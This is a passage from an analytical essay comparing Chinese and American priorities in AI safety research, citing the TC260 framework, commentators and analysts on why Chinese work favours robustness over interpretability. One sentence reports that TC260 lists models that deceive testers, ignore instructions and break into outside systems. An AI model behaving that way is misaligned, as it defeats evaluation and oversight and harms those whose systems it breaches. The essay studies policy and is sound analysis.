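Some observers think that money matters less than what people in each country worry about. If Chinese researchers and officials mainly wanted AI to be reliable, they would support robustness research and neglect research on systems that might escape control. The Chinese framework gives this view some support, since TC260 lists not only technical failures but also foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, argues that Americans fear AI escaping human control, while the Chinese authorities fear it disrupting the state and social order.

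The contrast is overstated, because TC260 also lists models that deceive testers, ignore instructions and break into outside systems. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the previous edition of TC260's document, which they treat as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Outlook India that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

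Western arguments about advanced AI are clearly available in Chinese, so ignorance of them isn't a good explanation either. The AI Frontiers author collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on the subject. The pieces generally summarised the essays' warnings credibly and with urgency, but often avoided sensitive topics such as competition between China and the United States. The author chose pieces that discussed the essays, so the collection can't show how many Chinese researchers share the concern.

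Chinese officials reject the suggestion that China should slow down. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, policy analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Robustness research fits that position because it promises systems that are both safer and more useful. Research meant to show that a system is too dangerous to build would be harder to defend. But interpretability research doesn't threaten progress any more than robustness research does, so this argument has the same weakness as the one about philanthropy.

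Different priorities may also affect how much Chinese safety work gets counted. Chinese regulators consider research on forbidden content or on keeping chatbots within political limits to be safety work, but much of it may fall outside ETO's definition. China's measured share of AI safety research would then be lower than its researchers would expect. The effect would be hard to estimate without reading a sample of papers, and it wouldn't explain why Chinese researchers publish so little on interpretability.

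Funding and government priorities are hard to separate in China, because the officials who set the priorities also control much of the money. Their concern can bring a subject money quickly, and their indifference can leave it without support, whereas an American donor can pay for research that the government ignores. Most of the evidence about Chinese views dates from 2024 onwards, after the growth in robustness research that they might explain, so it can't show whether the views came first. Interviews with researchers who chose their subjects between 2017 and 2020 would be more informative, as would a comparison with Chinese-trained researchers who took jobs at American universities in those years. If those who left moved into interpretability and alignment much more often than similar colleagues who stayed, funding and careers would be a more likely explanation than beliefs formed in China.
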